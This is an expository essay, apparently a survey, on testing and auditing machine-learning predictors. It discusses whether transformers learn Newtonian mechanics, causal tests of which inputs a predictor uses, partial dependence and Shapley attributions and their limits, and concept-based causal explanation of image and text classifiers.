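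In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newtonian mechanics. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in unseen systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planets did not move.

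Vafa and colleagues then examined how the network generalized from small amounts of new data. In Newtonian mechanics, a system's future depends on its state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 datasets, each with 100 examples labelled by a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network further on each. If the network had organized orbits by their Newtonian state, the copies should have generalized similarly for systems in similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The test doesn't require reading the weights, but it does require permission to train the model further, which is more than query access.

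Vafa and colleagues ran a more direct test by having the network predict the force itself. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance. As a check, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true states, and the same search on its predictions found Newton's law all five times.

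They interpret the five formulas as a sign that the network applies different rules to different slices of data. But all five samples came from the predictions of one network, and a formula search can return nonsense when predictions are poor. The formulas are therefore stronger evidence that the network hasn't learned Newton's law than that it has learned five other laws. The failure also occurs when the two bodies have more similar masses than a planet and its sun. For a network trained on ten million such pairs, the search returned the formula m₁/eʳ.

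Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. For each of five solar systems, the models received the planet's path and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were poor. Those models are now well behind the best, and the prompt did not ask them to apply physics, so the result reveals little about current models' knowledge of physics.

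Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what a network might learn instead. Networks trained on game transcripts predicted legal moves more than 99% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained one further to reconstruct the board, the boards it produced often had misplaced pieces but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Boards that allow the same moves are interchangeable for predicting a legal move, so the training task did little to make the network distinguish them.

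*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) replies that the orbit experiment made Newton's law needlessly hard to learn. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it had to learn which bins were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the best linear fit to the trained network's codes captured only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates. A network with codes this inaccurate would struggle to calculate distances, let alone forces.

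Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. These predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, but they still did not consistently encode Newton's force more accurately than the orbit's ellipse. When the networks could use 100 past positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from their activations with an R² of about 0.998 (where 1 is perfect), and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When the researchers allowed only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

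The reply finds a flaw in the original experiment but strengthens its main lesson. The networks that fitted ellipses predicted better, because a long history averages out noise. Anyone choosing the most accurate model would therefore have chosen the one without Newton's mechanism.

Being able to read the force from the network's activations in the Newtonian result does not prove that the network uses it. The new simulations also gave every sun the same gravitational pull, whereas the sun's mass varied tenfold in the original data. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network limited to two positions could not work out an unknown mass.

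Success at a task, like accurate prediction, does not determine a model's internal structure. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents with a component, called a world model, that is meant to predict the effects of actions. Some agents that learned from images earned high rewards on simple control tasks even though their world models predicted poorly after a few steps. For one type of agent, TD-MPC2, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that estimated rewards and chose actions, and planned with the world model alone. Performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, which suggests that the other parts had been compensating for the world model's poor predictions. This is compatible with the theorems about capable agents, which apply to agents that succeed across many goals or environments and do not identify which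 part of the agent holds the knowledge.

To infer a model's mechanism from its behaviour, an investigator must assume that no rival mechanism would predict equally well in the conditions tested. Liu and colleagues brought their network closer to meeting this assumption by making its prediction of the next position depend only on the last two. An investigator could also meet it by using data for which rival mechanisms would give different predictions, such as orbits disturbed by a passing star.

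### Too many questions to ask

Even when queries could settle a question, it may take too many of them. Suppose a model has 30 yes-or-no inputs and penalizes exactly one of the 2³⁰ (more than a billion) possible combinations. Until an auditor enters that combination, the model gives the same answers as a model with no penalty. Finding it takes about half a billion queries on average, and no strategy does better unless the auditor knows something about the penalty.

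Other functions are hard to learn because doing so would take too much computation. Cryptographers have designed pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key. They believe that nobody without the key can distinguish the outputs from random ones in a feasible time. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so a network of moderate size can compute such a function. If the cryptographers are right, no efficient method can learn every network of that size from queries, or even predict every such network's answers to new queries much better than chance. Under similar assumptions, a developer can plant dependences that provably no efficient tester can detect by queries.

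Some of these questions remain hard even with internal access. A program might lower the scores of people in group 1 only if their other answers satisfy a long logical formula. Group is then a direct cause of the score if and only if some set of answers satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a set exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known method solves every case quickly, so an auditor with all the code could still be unable to tell whether group ever affects the score.

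Certification is similarly difficult. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any edit within a cost limit separates two candidates is also NP-complete, even if each variable has at most two direct causes and all changes cost the same. The problem becomes manageable if edits may change only a few inputs. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, for example, there are 4,525 ways to change one, two or three of them in a given application.

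These are worst cases, and researchers have recovered the weights of some networks from queries alone. Auditors can also avoid much of the testing if they assume that any dependence worth finding affects a reasonable share of cases. If changing an input would alter the output in at least 1% of cases, testing 300 random cases gives at least a 95% chance of finding one. The same 300 tests would almost certainly miss the penalty that applies to a single combination in a billion.

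## What changing one input shows about the predictor and about the world

In each of those 300 tests, the auditor enters a case, changes one input and enters the case again. With query access, this is the simplest way to find the direct causes of a prediction. If the output changes even once, the input is a direct cause, but if it never changes, the input may still matter in a case the auditor did not try.

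Raskutti and colleagues distinguish an input that is irrelevant everywhere from one that is irrelevant only near a particular case. If a lender ignores income above $100,000, an applicant who earns $150,000 can raise the figure on her form without changing her score. Income is still a direct cause of the scores of applicants who earn less than $100,000.

An input can also be a direct cause of a decision without changing the average outcome. Raskutti and colleagues give an example with two coin tosses, which works like a predictor that approves people who tick exactly one of two boxes. If half of all applicants tick each box, independently, the approval rate is 50% both for those who tick the first box and for those who don't. Yet changing only that box reverses every decision, so an auditor should compare outputs case by case before averaging them.

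Some developers instead delete an input, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. Retraining produces a different predictor, so the result does not show whether the original one uses the input. If every applicant's branch matches their postcode, deleting postcode does not reduce accuracy, even if the deployed formula uses postcode and ignores branch.

### Finding direct causes in past records

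An investigator with only logged data cannot change an input and rerun the predictor, but can compare people who differ in that input and match on all the others. Chen and Bhatia prove when this comparison is as good as changing the input. In the predictor's own graph, or "predictive graph", inputs may share hidden causes with one another but not with the prediction. If every combination of inputs has a positive probability, an input is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the prediction depends on it given all the other inputs.

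The lender's files meet this condition. Among people with low incomes, those in district 0 score 0.20 and those in district 1 score 0.10, so postcode is a direct cause of the score. The test would fail if the files also had a branch column that always matched the postcode. Neither column would add information once the other was known, so the test would wrongly rule out both as direct causes, although the score depends on at least one of them.

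Raskutti and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous inputs. It requires that the output be an exact and reasonably smooth function of the inputs, and that the other inputs not determine the one under test. A deterministic predictor's output is always an exact function of the recorded inputs, which is rarely true of outcomes in the world. The conclusion covers only the range of inputs that occurs in the data.

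Even where these results apply, the test can require impossibly many records. If 100 yes-or-no inputs have to match, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to fill. Chen and Bhatia avoid this by looking for the output's Markov boundary, the smallest set of inputs that makes all the others uninformative about the output. For the lender's score, that set is {postcode, income}, because group adds no information about the score once those two are known.

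They prove that the direct causes form a unique Markov boundary under either of two assumptions, canonicity or weak faithfulness. Canonicity means that some causal graph, not necessarily the predictor's own, implies exactly the independences in the data. Weak faithfulness means that the output depends on each direct cause no matter which other inputs the investigator holds fixed. The predictor with two boxes violates both assumptions, because its output is unrelated to either box alone.

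Weak faithfulness permits a fast method called adjacency search. It begins with every input as a candidate and drops any candidate that is independent of the output, first with nothing held fixed, then with one other candidate held fixed, then two, and so on. If the lender's files have a column for group, the search runs as follows:

1. With nothing held fixed, the score depends on group (0.50 against 0.35), postcode (0.55 against 0.30) and income (0.66 against 0.13). All three stay.
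2. Within each district, both groups have the same share of high incomes and therefore the same scores, so the search drops group. Postcode still matters among people with the same income, and income among people in the same district.
3. Only two candidates remain, and the search has already tested each with the other held fixed. It stops and returns postcode and income.

Chen and Bhatia's main improvement is a rule for skipping tests. Suppose the form also records the day of the week, which is unrelated to the other inputs. Once the search has found that the score depends on postcode, it can skip testing postcode with the day held fixed, because fixing an unrelated input cannot remove the dependence. More generally, the search can skip any test in which the candidate and the fixed inputs split into two sets that are independent of each other.

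In experiments on random models with 100 variables, using 100,000 records from each, the rule cut the number of tests from 4,309 to 2,142 and the time from 6.5 to 3.0 seconds when the output had ten direct causes. Accuracy stayed at about 85%. Under canonicity alone, the search must also examine the surroundings of other inputs, and the savings were much smaller. On the densest graphs, the time fell only from 1,866 to 1,755 seconds, and accuracy was 71%.

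An auditor should expect lower accuracy than this. When an algorithm returned too many causes, the researchers kept only the true number of them, choosing those with the strongest evidence. An auditor would not know that number. The records also came from randomly generated probability models, so the experiments do not show how often trained predictors satisfy the assumptions.

### Estimating the size of an effect from records

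Independence tests show whether an input matters, but not how much. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, estimate the size of each input's effect with statistical methods for treatments that were not assigned at random. They take one input as the treatment and weight the records so that it is no longer associated with the other inputs. They then measure how the output varies with the treatment in the weighted records.

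The lender's raw gap of 0.53 between income groups is confounded by postcode. Weighting each record by the inverse of the probability of its income in its district removes this confounding by giving both groups the same mix of districts. The weighted averages are 0.65 and 0.15, and their difference of 0.50 equals the coefficient in the lender's formula.

These methods assume that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome, which holds for a predictor if the logs contain all of its inputs. But they also require every value of the treatment to occur with every combination of the other inputs.

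Khademi and Honavar's simulation comes close to violating that last condition. They generated 1,000 cases with 12 inputs each. The first three inputs were all near 1 in one class and all near −1 in the other, and the other nine were noise. A neural network predicted the class, and six estimators measured the effect of each input on its output. All six gave significant effects for the first three inputs, but the estimates ranged from 0.54 to 2.67. Almost no cases had one of these inputs near 1 and another near −1, so the data contained little evidence about their separate effects.

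Khademi and Honavar report that none of the nine noise inputs affected the output. But one of them, the twelfth input, had a significant effect at their 5% level with four of the six estimators (p = 0.04). This could be a false alarm, since nine independent tests at that level produce at least one 37% of the time. The effect could also be real, because a network can learn a slight dependence on noise during training. Changing the twelfth input and running the network again would have shown which was true.

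The estimators disagreed more on a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, sex and 16 voice measurements. Their estimates of the effect of age were all between 15 and 17. For one of the five measures of jitter, an irregularity in the voice, the estimates ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, and some positive and some negative estimates were statistically significant. An auditor with only such logs could reasonably report that the predictor uses age, but not how it uses that measure of jitter.

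### Changing one input for everyone

With query access, a tester can summarize an input's effect by giving everyone the same value of it, leaving their other inputs alone and averaging the outputs. A partial dependence plot shows this average for each value. If g is the predictor and c₁ to cₙ are the other inputs of n people, the height of the plot at x is

PD(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ g(x, cᵢ)

If everyone's postcode is set to district 0, the lender's average score is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.475. For district 1 it is 0.375, so the difference is 0.10. If everyone's income is set to high, the average is 0.65, and if it is set to low, the average is 0.15, a difference of 0.50.

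Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this formula matches Pearl's back-door adjustment, which works out the effect of an intervention in the world from observational data:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] · P(C = c), summed over the values c

Partial dependence is the predictor's average output when one input, X, is set to a fixed value and the other inputs, C, vary as they do in the population. It equals the back-door adjustment formula for the effect of X on the outcome, Y, if the predictor gives the expected value of Y for every combination of inputs. The formula is valid if C meets the back-door criterion. No variable in C may be an effect of X, even an indirect one, and together the variables must block every path in the causal graph between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Common causes of X and Y create misleading associations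 through such paths.

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements for reading a plot causally: a model that predicts well, domain knowledge expressed as a causal diagram, and a suitable visualization tool. The first two are needed only for conclusions about the world. A partial dependence plot shows how the predictor responds to changes in an input, even if the predictor is inaccurate and no causal diagram is available.

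Suppose the lender's score is each applicant's true probability of repaying, and that postcode and income have no hidden causes in common with repayment. Postcode is not an effect of income, and adjusting for it blocks the path from income through postcode to repayment. The 0.50 is therefore the effect of income on repayment, without the confounding that is present in the raw difference of 0.53. But income is an effect of postcode, so the plot for postcode fails the criterion. The plot gives 0.10, whereas moving people between districts would change their probability of repaying by 0.25.

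In a town where income determined postcode instead, the two plots would be identical, but the 0.10 would be the whole effect of postcode. The 0.50 would leave out the part of income's effect that runs through postcode, and income's total effect would be the raw difference of 0.53.

Zhao and Hastie apply the method to house prices in 506 areas around Boston, using three different machine-learning models. Predicted prices barely respond to air pollution until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, then drop. To read this causally, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution affects none of the other predictors, which they acknowledge is a subjective judgement. The assumption is doubtful because one of those predictors is the share of residents with low social status, and pollution may influence who lives in an area. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining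 confounding.

Partial dependence can also mislead about the predictor itself, because it averages over combinations of inputs that may never occur. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) concerns deliberate attacks on partial dependence plots, and the lender could attempt one. Suppose again that everyone's branch matches their district. The lender secretly adds 0.2 to the score of any application from district 1 at branch 0. No real applicant has that combination, so no real score changes. But when the auditor sets everyone's postcode to district 1, half of the applications receive the bonus. The average rises from 0.375 to 0.475, and postcode appears to have no effect.

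An auditor can expose this trick by plotting a separate curve for each person, called an individual conditional expectation curve. Changing the postcode from district 0 to district 1 would raise everyone's score by 0.10 at branch 0 and lower it by 0.10 at branch 1. The curves would also show the effect of the two boxes that averages hide.

### Letting the other inputs respond

An investigator who wants the total effect of postcode on the score must specify how income responds to postcode. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) combine the predictor with an investigator-supplied causal model of its inputs. To produce a total dependence plot, they set one input, use the causal model to update the inputs which that input affects, and feed the results to the predictor.

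For the lender, this method recovers the total drop of 0.25 between districts. It can also divide the drop into a direct effect of 0.10, measured with income held at its observed value, and an indirect effect of 0.15, measured by letting income respond while the postcode on the form stays the same. Loftus and colleagues prove that an ordinary partial dependence plot always shows the direct effect.

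In a simulation that illustrates the method, parents' income raises school funding, and both affect graduates' salaries. When funding is held fixed, higher parental income lowers salaries. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, nevertheless predicted higher salaries for higher parental income at the same level of funding. The forest may have used parental income as a stand-in for funding, since the two rise together. The plot correctly describes the forest, but anyone who read it as a description of the simulated world would get the direction of income's direct effect wrong.

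If the investigator is unsure of the causal model, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the results for every plausible one. The lender's files on postcode and income do not show whether district affects income, so the plots would show a total effect of postcode anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25. In an example with breast cancer data, a causal discovery algorithm could not determine whether cell size affects cell shape or the reverse, so the researchers examined both directions.

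Supplying a causal model is a greater burden than Loftus and colleagues suggest. They argue that ordinary plots also need something from outside, a dataset that may be unrepresentative. But an auditor can compare a dataset with the population it is meant to represent, and often cannot tell from records alone which causal model is right. With a causal model, the auditor can still state which part of a total effect comes from the predictor and which part depends on assumptions about society.

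### Dividing one person's score among its inputs

Lenders often have to explain a particular decision. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each input a share of the difference between one person's score and the average score. An input's share is the change in the expected score when that person's value for it is revealed, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time. SHAP, a widely used software package, computes approximate Shapley values for machine-learning models.

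Until all the inputs are revealed, the missing ones need values, and researchers disagree about where those values should come from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the two main options. The interventional version draws the missing inputs from the whole population, as if the tester had edited the known fields without changing the others. The conditional version draws them only from people who share the known values. The two versions are equivalent when the inputs are independent.

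*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third option, which intervenes on the known inputs in the world and uses a causal graph to work out how the others respond. Suppose the lender's form asks for group, though the formula ignores it. An applicant from group 1 and district 1 with a low income scores 0.10, which is 0.325 below the average of 0.425. The three versions divide the shortfall as follows:

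| How to fill in missing inputs | Group | Postcode | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the form | 0 | −0.050 | −0.275 |
| Condition on the known values | −0.029 | −0.059 | −0.237 |
| Intervene in the town | −0.030 | −0.065 | −0.230 |

The conditional version gives group a share because learning that someone belongs to group 1 lowers their expected score from 0.425 to 0.35. The third version gives group a share because group affects district, which affects income. These two versions would differ more if the form included a bus route that depended on district but affected nothing. The conditional version would give the route a share of the shortfall because the route is evidence about district, while the other two versions would give it zero.

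Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version with a simpler case. A predictor returns the first of two inputs, which always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The conditional version attributes 0.25 to each input, although the predictor ignores the second. The interventional version attributes all 0.5 to the first.

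Giving credit to an unused input, as the conditional version does, seems to break a rule that makes Shapley values attractive. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) states the rule that a player who contributes nothing to any coalition receives zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that this rule applies to the expected scores when inputs are missing, not to the predictor's formula, and in the conditional version the unused input does change those expected scores. They also point out that the original theory behind SHAP required conditioning, which the software approximated with the interventional version because it was easier to compute. They think the approximation was the right quantity and that efforts to "improve" it made it worse.

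*Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes to Aas, Jullum and Løland the opposing argument that intervention can query the predictor about people who could not exist. If a form asks for age and years of work, intervention may combine an age of 20 with 30 years of work. The predictor's output for that application may be erratic, and can lead to implausibly large attributions when inputs are strongly correlated. This matters in risk management, where the aim is to understand scores for realistic customers.

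Stating the question precisely settles much of the dispute. An auditor who wants to know whether a predictor uses group needs the interventional version, because only edits to the form separate use from association. The conditional version shows what an observer can learn about the score from the inputs, and the causal version can be used to answer questions about the world if its graph is right. A report that gives group a share of −0.03 without naming the version could lead a reader to think that the lender uses group when it does not.

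### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Auditors often rank inputs by their average Shapley values to see which matter most. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if retraining can change which of two correlated inputs a model relies on more. They call a ranking faithful if it matches the importance of inputs in each model, stable if it stays the same when developers retrain with a different random seed, and complete if it has no ties.

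The proof uses two models, one that relies more on income and one that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete and stable ranking must put the same input first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. When the two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training method favours neither, each comes first in half of retrained models.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when no clear difference remains. The average describes what a training method tends to produce, but it may not describe the one model a lender has deployed.

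They conclude too broadly that audits which use SHAP to look for proxies for protected attributes are provably unreliable when inputs are correlated. If one version of a model relies on postcode and the next relies on branch, an audit that reports this difference is correct about both. The theorem only rules out applying one version's ranking to the next, so an auditor should repeat the analysis whenever the developer retrains the model.

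### What an attribution leaves open

Even a correct Shapley value for a fixed model can be a poor guide to how the model's output would change if an input changed. Suppose incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and a lender's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range. An applicant with $50,000 scores 0.5, the average, so her income has a Shapley value of zero. Yet a raise of $10,000 would increase her score by 0.1. If another lender's score peaked at $60,000 and then fell, someone with $70,000 might have a positive Shapley value for income even though a raise would lower their score.

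In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline cases. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to an input along a straight path from a baseline to the case in question.

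The theorem concerns someone who uses only the attribution for one case to choose between two descriptions of the model near that case, such as whether its output rises or falls with income. It assumes that the input can vary continuously within a neighbourhood of the case, that some baseline cases lie outside this neighbourhood, and that the model could be any of a wide class of piecewise linear functions. Moderately sized neural networks can represent these functions.

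The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even if output rises with income in one and falls in the other. No rule based on the attribution can distinguish the two kinds better than guessing for all such models. In the worst case, the rule's rates of correct identification for the two kinds add up to at most 100%, which a coin toss also achieves by being right 50% of the time for each.

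Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. The theorem shows that this inference is invalid in general, though the conclusion may have been true for those criteria. A nonzero interventional Shapley value does prove that the predictor uses the input somewhere, though not necessarily near the case in question.

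A worst-case theorem might matter little in practice if trained networks are simpler than the proof allows, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could identify whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

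They recommend instead querying the model about the change of interest. To find out whether a raise would help an applicant, an auditor can enter the higher income. Testing whether any change within a range matters takes more queries, and the auditor can calculate how many if there is a limit on how steeply the output can vary. In one of their examples, the output changes by at most one unit for each unit of input, and the auditor wants to detect a response of 0.01 to input changes of up to 0.05. Their formula implies that five random queries detect such a response to a single input with a probability of over 90%. For ten inputs that may change together, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, reaching the same probability takes roughly 20,000 queries.

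## Explaining predictions by concepts instead of raw inputs

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser argue in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2025) that the patterns that make a difference to a prediction often involve many inputs at once, such as the lighting of a photograph. A watermark on an X-ray, for example, covers many pixels, and changing one of them would probably leave the output the same. Similarly, deleting one "she" from a CV leaves the others to reveal the applicant's gender. When Sani and colleagues applied SHAP to a network that classifies birds, it highlighted pixels on the bird but did not show whether the shape of the wing or its pattern mattered, because both occupy the same pixels.

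Concepts such as "wing shape" avoid this problem but can introduce confounding. A list of concepts may leave out something the predictor responds to, and the omission can make other concepts look influential when they are not. Nothing can confound the relationship between an image's pixels and the prediction, because the predictor computes its output from the pixels alone.

Suppose a skin-cancer classifier flags a photograph if and only if a doctor has drawn an ink mark beside the mole. Half of the moles are malignant. Doctors mark 80% of malignant moles and 20% of harmless ones, regardless of shape. Of the malignant moles, 70% are asymmetric, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. An analyst who has labels for asymmetry but not for ink will find that the classifier flags 72.5% of asymmetric moles and 35% of symmetric ones, yet editing a photograph to make the mole asymmetric would never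 change the output.

Sani and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues in which violet ink marks significantly changed how likely a commercial network was to classify a lesion as cancerous. The researchers could attribute the change to the ink because they had images of the same lesions with and without it.

### Adding the prediction to a graph of concepts

Sani and colleagues propose a way to separate causes from mere associations using only logged predictions and images labelled with concepts. They treat the prediction as one more variable alongside the concepts and rule out the possibility that it causes any of them, because a network's output cannot change what is in the picture. They then run FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an established algorithm that searches for causal structure while allowing for hidden common causes.

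FCI starts with a link between every pair of variables. It then uses tests of independence to remove links and to work out the directions of those that remain, as far as the data allow. A link between a concept and the prediction can take three forms:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Concept → prediction | The concept is a cause of the prediction |
| Concept ↔ prediction | The concept is not a cause, but a hidden common cause affects both |
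| Concept ○→ prediction | The concept is a cause, or a hidden common cause affects both, or both are true |

With enough data, these readings are correct if the independences come from the graph's structure rather than from effects that happen to cancel out.

An arrow may represent an indirect effect, so an arrow from a protected attribute does not show that the predictor itself uses that attribute. In the earlier lender example, if the analyst had no labels for postcode or income, an arrow from group to score would be correct even though the lender's formula ignores group.

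### Shapes, birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on simulated images containing bars, circles and triangles. Vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely, and both horizontal bars and circles made triangles more likely. A neural network detected the shapes, and a formula fitted to 20,000 images used the detections to predict a yes-or-no label. The formula predicts "yes" only when an image has both a horizontal and a vertical bar. It was right for 77.89% of images.

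The researchers then withheld the labels for horizontal bars and ran FCI. It correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction. Triangles were associated with the prediction, and FCI correctly gave them a ↔ link. It could rule out triangles as a cause because circles make triangles more likely. If triangles affected the prediction, circles would be associated with it too, but they were not. Since the prediction can't cause triangles either, its association with triangles must come from something unlabelled.

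Without the circles, FCI could not have ruled out triangles as a cause. Real datasets may have no variable that helps in this way, and Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the method can then give only weak conclusions.

Their second test used a network that sorts photographs of birds into nine groups, such as gulls and sparrows. The dataset had 3,538 photographs, and the network classified 86.57% of the 529 test images correctly. The researchers merged 312 annotations into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data. They measured a feature's stability by how often it had a → or ○→ link to the prediction. The most stable features were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape.

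In a 2023 version of the paper, Sani and colleagues reported a different top three: size, eye colour and bill shape. The network's accuracy was the same in both versions. The main difference they describe in the analysis is the significance threshold for the independence tests, which was 0.00001 in 2023 and 0.05 in 2025. A lower threshold requires much stronger evidence to keep a link. If this choice can replace all three top features, an auditor should report results at several thresholds.

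Merging the annotations also weakens the finding that wing colour was unimportant. Sani and colleagues put blue, yellow and red wings in one category, so their analysis could not have shown whether the network distinguished birds by those colours.

The third test concerned pneumonia. Sani and colleagues used 240 chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia, and labelled them for seven findings extracted from radiologists' reports. The network classified 41 of 55 test images correctly (74.55%), but the test set was so small that its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 84%. The possible causes of the network's predictions that were stable across 100 resamples were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), effusion (fluid around the lung) and infiltration (dense material in the lung).

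Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia. However, their controls were only X-rays whose reports mentioned no findings, so every labelled finding in the dataset belongs to a pneumonia patient. Anything the network used to recognize those patients, even a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image, would then be associated with the findings. The stability measure can't rule this out, because it counts ○→ links, which are compatible with a hidden common cause, so a finding could have such a link in all 100 resamples without affecting the prediction.

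### Missing, mislabelled and redundant concepts

Leaving out a concept can hide a real cause as well as suggest a false one. Sani and colleagues give an example with three concepts, one of which has a nonzero causal Shapley value. If an analyst leaves out another concept that affects both that one and the prediction, the calculated value can be zero.

Wrong labels have a similar effect to missing ones. Suppose the analyst of the skin-cancer classifier obtains labels for ink marks, but one label in ten is wrong. Among photographs labelled as unmarked, the classifier will flag 23% of asymmetric moles and only 6% of symmetric ones. Asymmetry still appears to matter because some of these photographs do contain ink, and the inked ones more often show asymmetric moles. More photographs would only make the false link look more certain. The X-ray labels can contain this kind of error, since a finding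 the radiologist saw but did not mention counts as absent.

Problems also arise when one concept determines another, as they did when every applicant's branch matched their postcode. If the birds with forked tails were exactly the birds with pointed wings, FCI could remove the links from both features to the prediction, even if the network relied on one of them. Sani and colleagues assume that no labelled concept determines another, so someone has to choose the concepts carefully.

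They looked for software that could choose concepts automatically but found none suitable. Some methods needed labelled objects, and others produced compact numerical summaries of images that did not correspond to anything a person could name.

### Finding an image's causal features with fewer experiments

An auditor who can query the model can avoid many of these problems by editing images. Sani and colleagues describe a 2020 case in which Google's image-recognition service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand beige, the label changed to "monocular". This suggests that skin colour affected the label, though the edit may also have changed the contrast between the hand and the object.

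Such experiments are cheap when the subject is a program, but expensive when it is a person or a brain cell. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, prove a result that reduces the number required. Suppose people view images and sometimes press a button. A hidden factor, present half of the time, adds a vertical bar to the image and separately raises the probability of a press by 0.3. A horizontal bar raises it by 0.4, and the probability is otherwise 0.1. The observed probabilities then differ from those that an experimenter would get by choosing the image:

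| Image | Probability of a press when the image occurs naturally | Probability when an experimenter shows it |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Images with the same observed probability form an observational class, and images with the same probability under experiment form a causal class. This example has four observational classes but only two causal ones, because only the horizontal bar has an effect. In almost all models of this kind, each causal class consists of one or more whole observational classes, a result called the causal coarsening theorem. An experimenter therefore needs to test only one image from each observational class, or four images in this example, even if there are thousands.

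The exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. If the hidden factor also raised the probability by 0.4, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5 and so fall into the same class. But their probabilities under experiment would be 0.3 and 0.7, so testing one image from the class would give the wrong answer for the other kind. With limited data, nearly equal observed probabilities could cause the same mistake.

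In a simulation of the bar example, Chalupka and colleagues used the theorem to label images by their causal class and trained a network on those labels. They then used the network to make small edits that should change an image's effect. At first about 40% of the edits failed, but after 20 rounds of testing them and retraining the network, only about 6% did. By then the edits added or removed horizontal bars and left vertical ones alone. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to effects that, like images, consist of many small measurements.

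The theorem does not help when the predictor sees only the image. As Sani and colleagues point out, the image and the output then have no hidden common cause, so the observational and causal classes are identical. The theorem could help an auditor if something else also influenced the decision, such as an interview that the auditor did not see. Even then, the result would be a set of edited images, and a person would still have to work out which concept the edits had changed.

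### Changing one concept in a text

The effect of a concept on a predictor f is the difference in its average output when an intervention sets the concept C to one value, c′, instead of another, c:

E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here X is the text. The natural way to estimate a concept's effect on a single passage's prediction is to rewrite the passage with only that concept changed and compare the model's outputs for the two versions.

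It is hard to change one concept in a text without changing anything else. In the restaurant review "The waiter ignored us, but the pasta was superb", making the pasta awful also means changing "but" to "and", because the two clauses no longer contrast. Any effect of that word change on the prediction will then look like an effect of the food. An editor may also unintentionally change the length or tone of a passage. One way to measure such side effects is to have the editor rephrase the passage without changing any concept and see how much the predictor's output changes.

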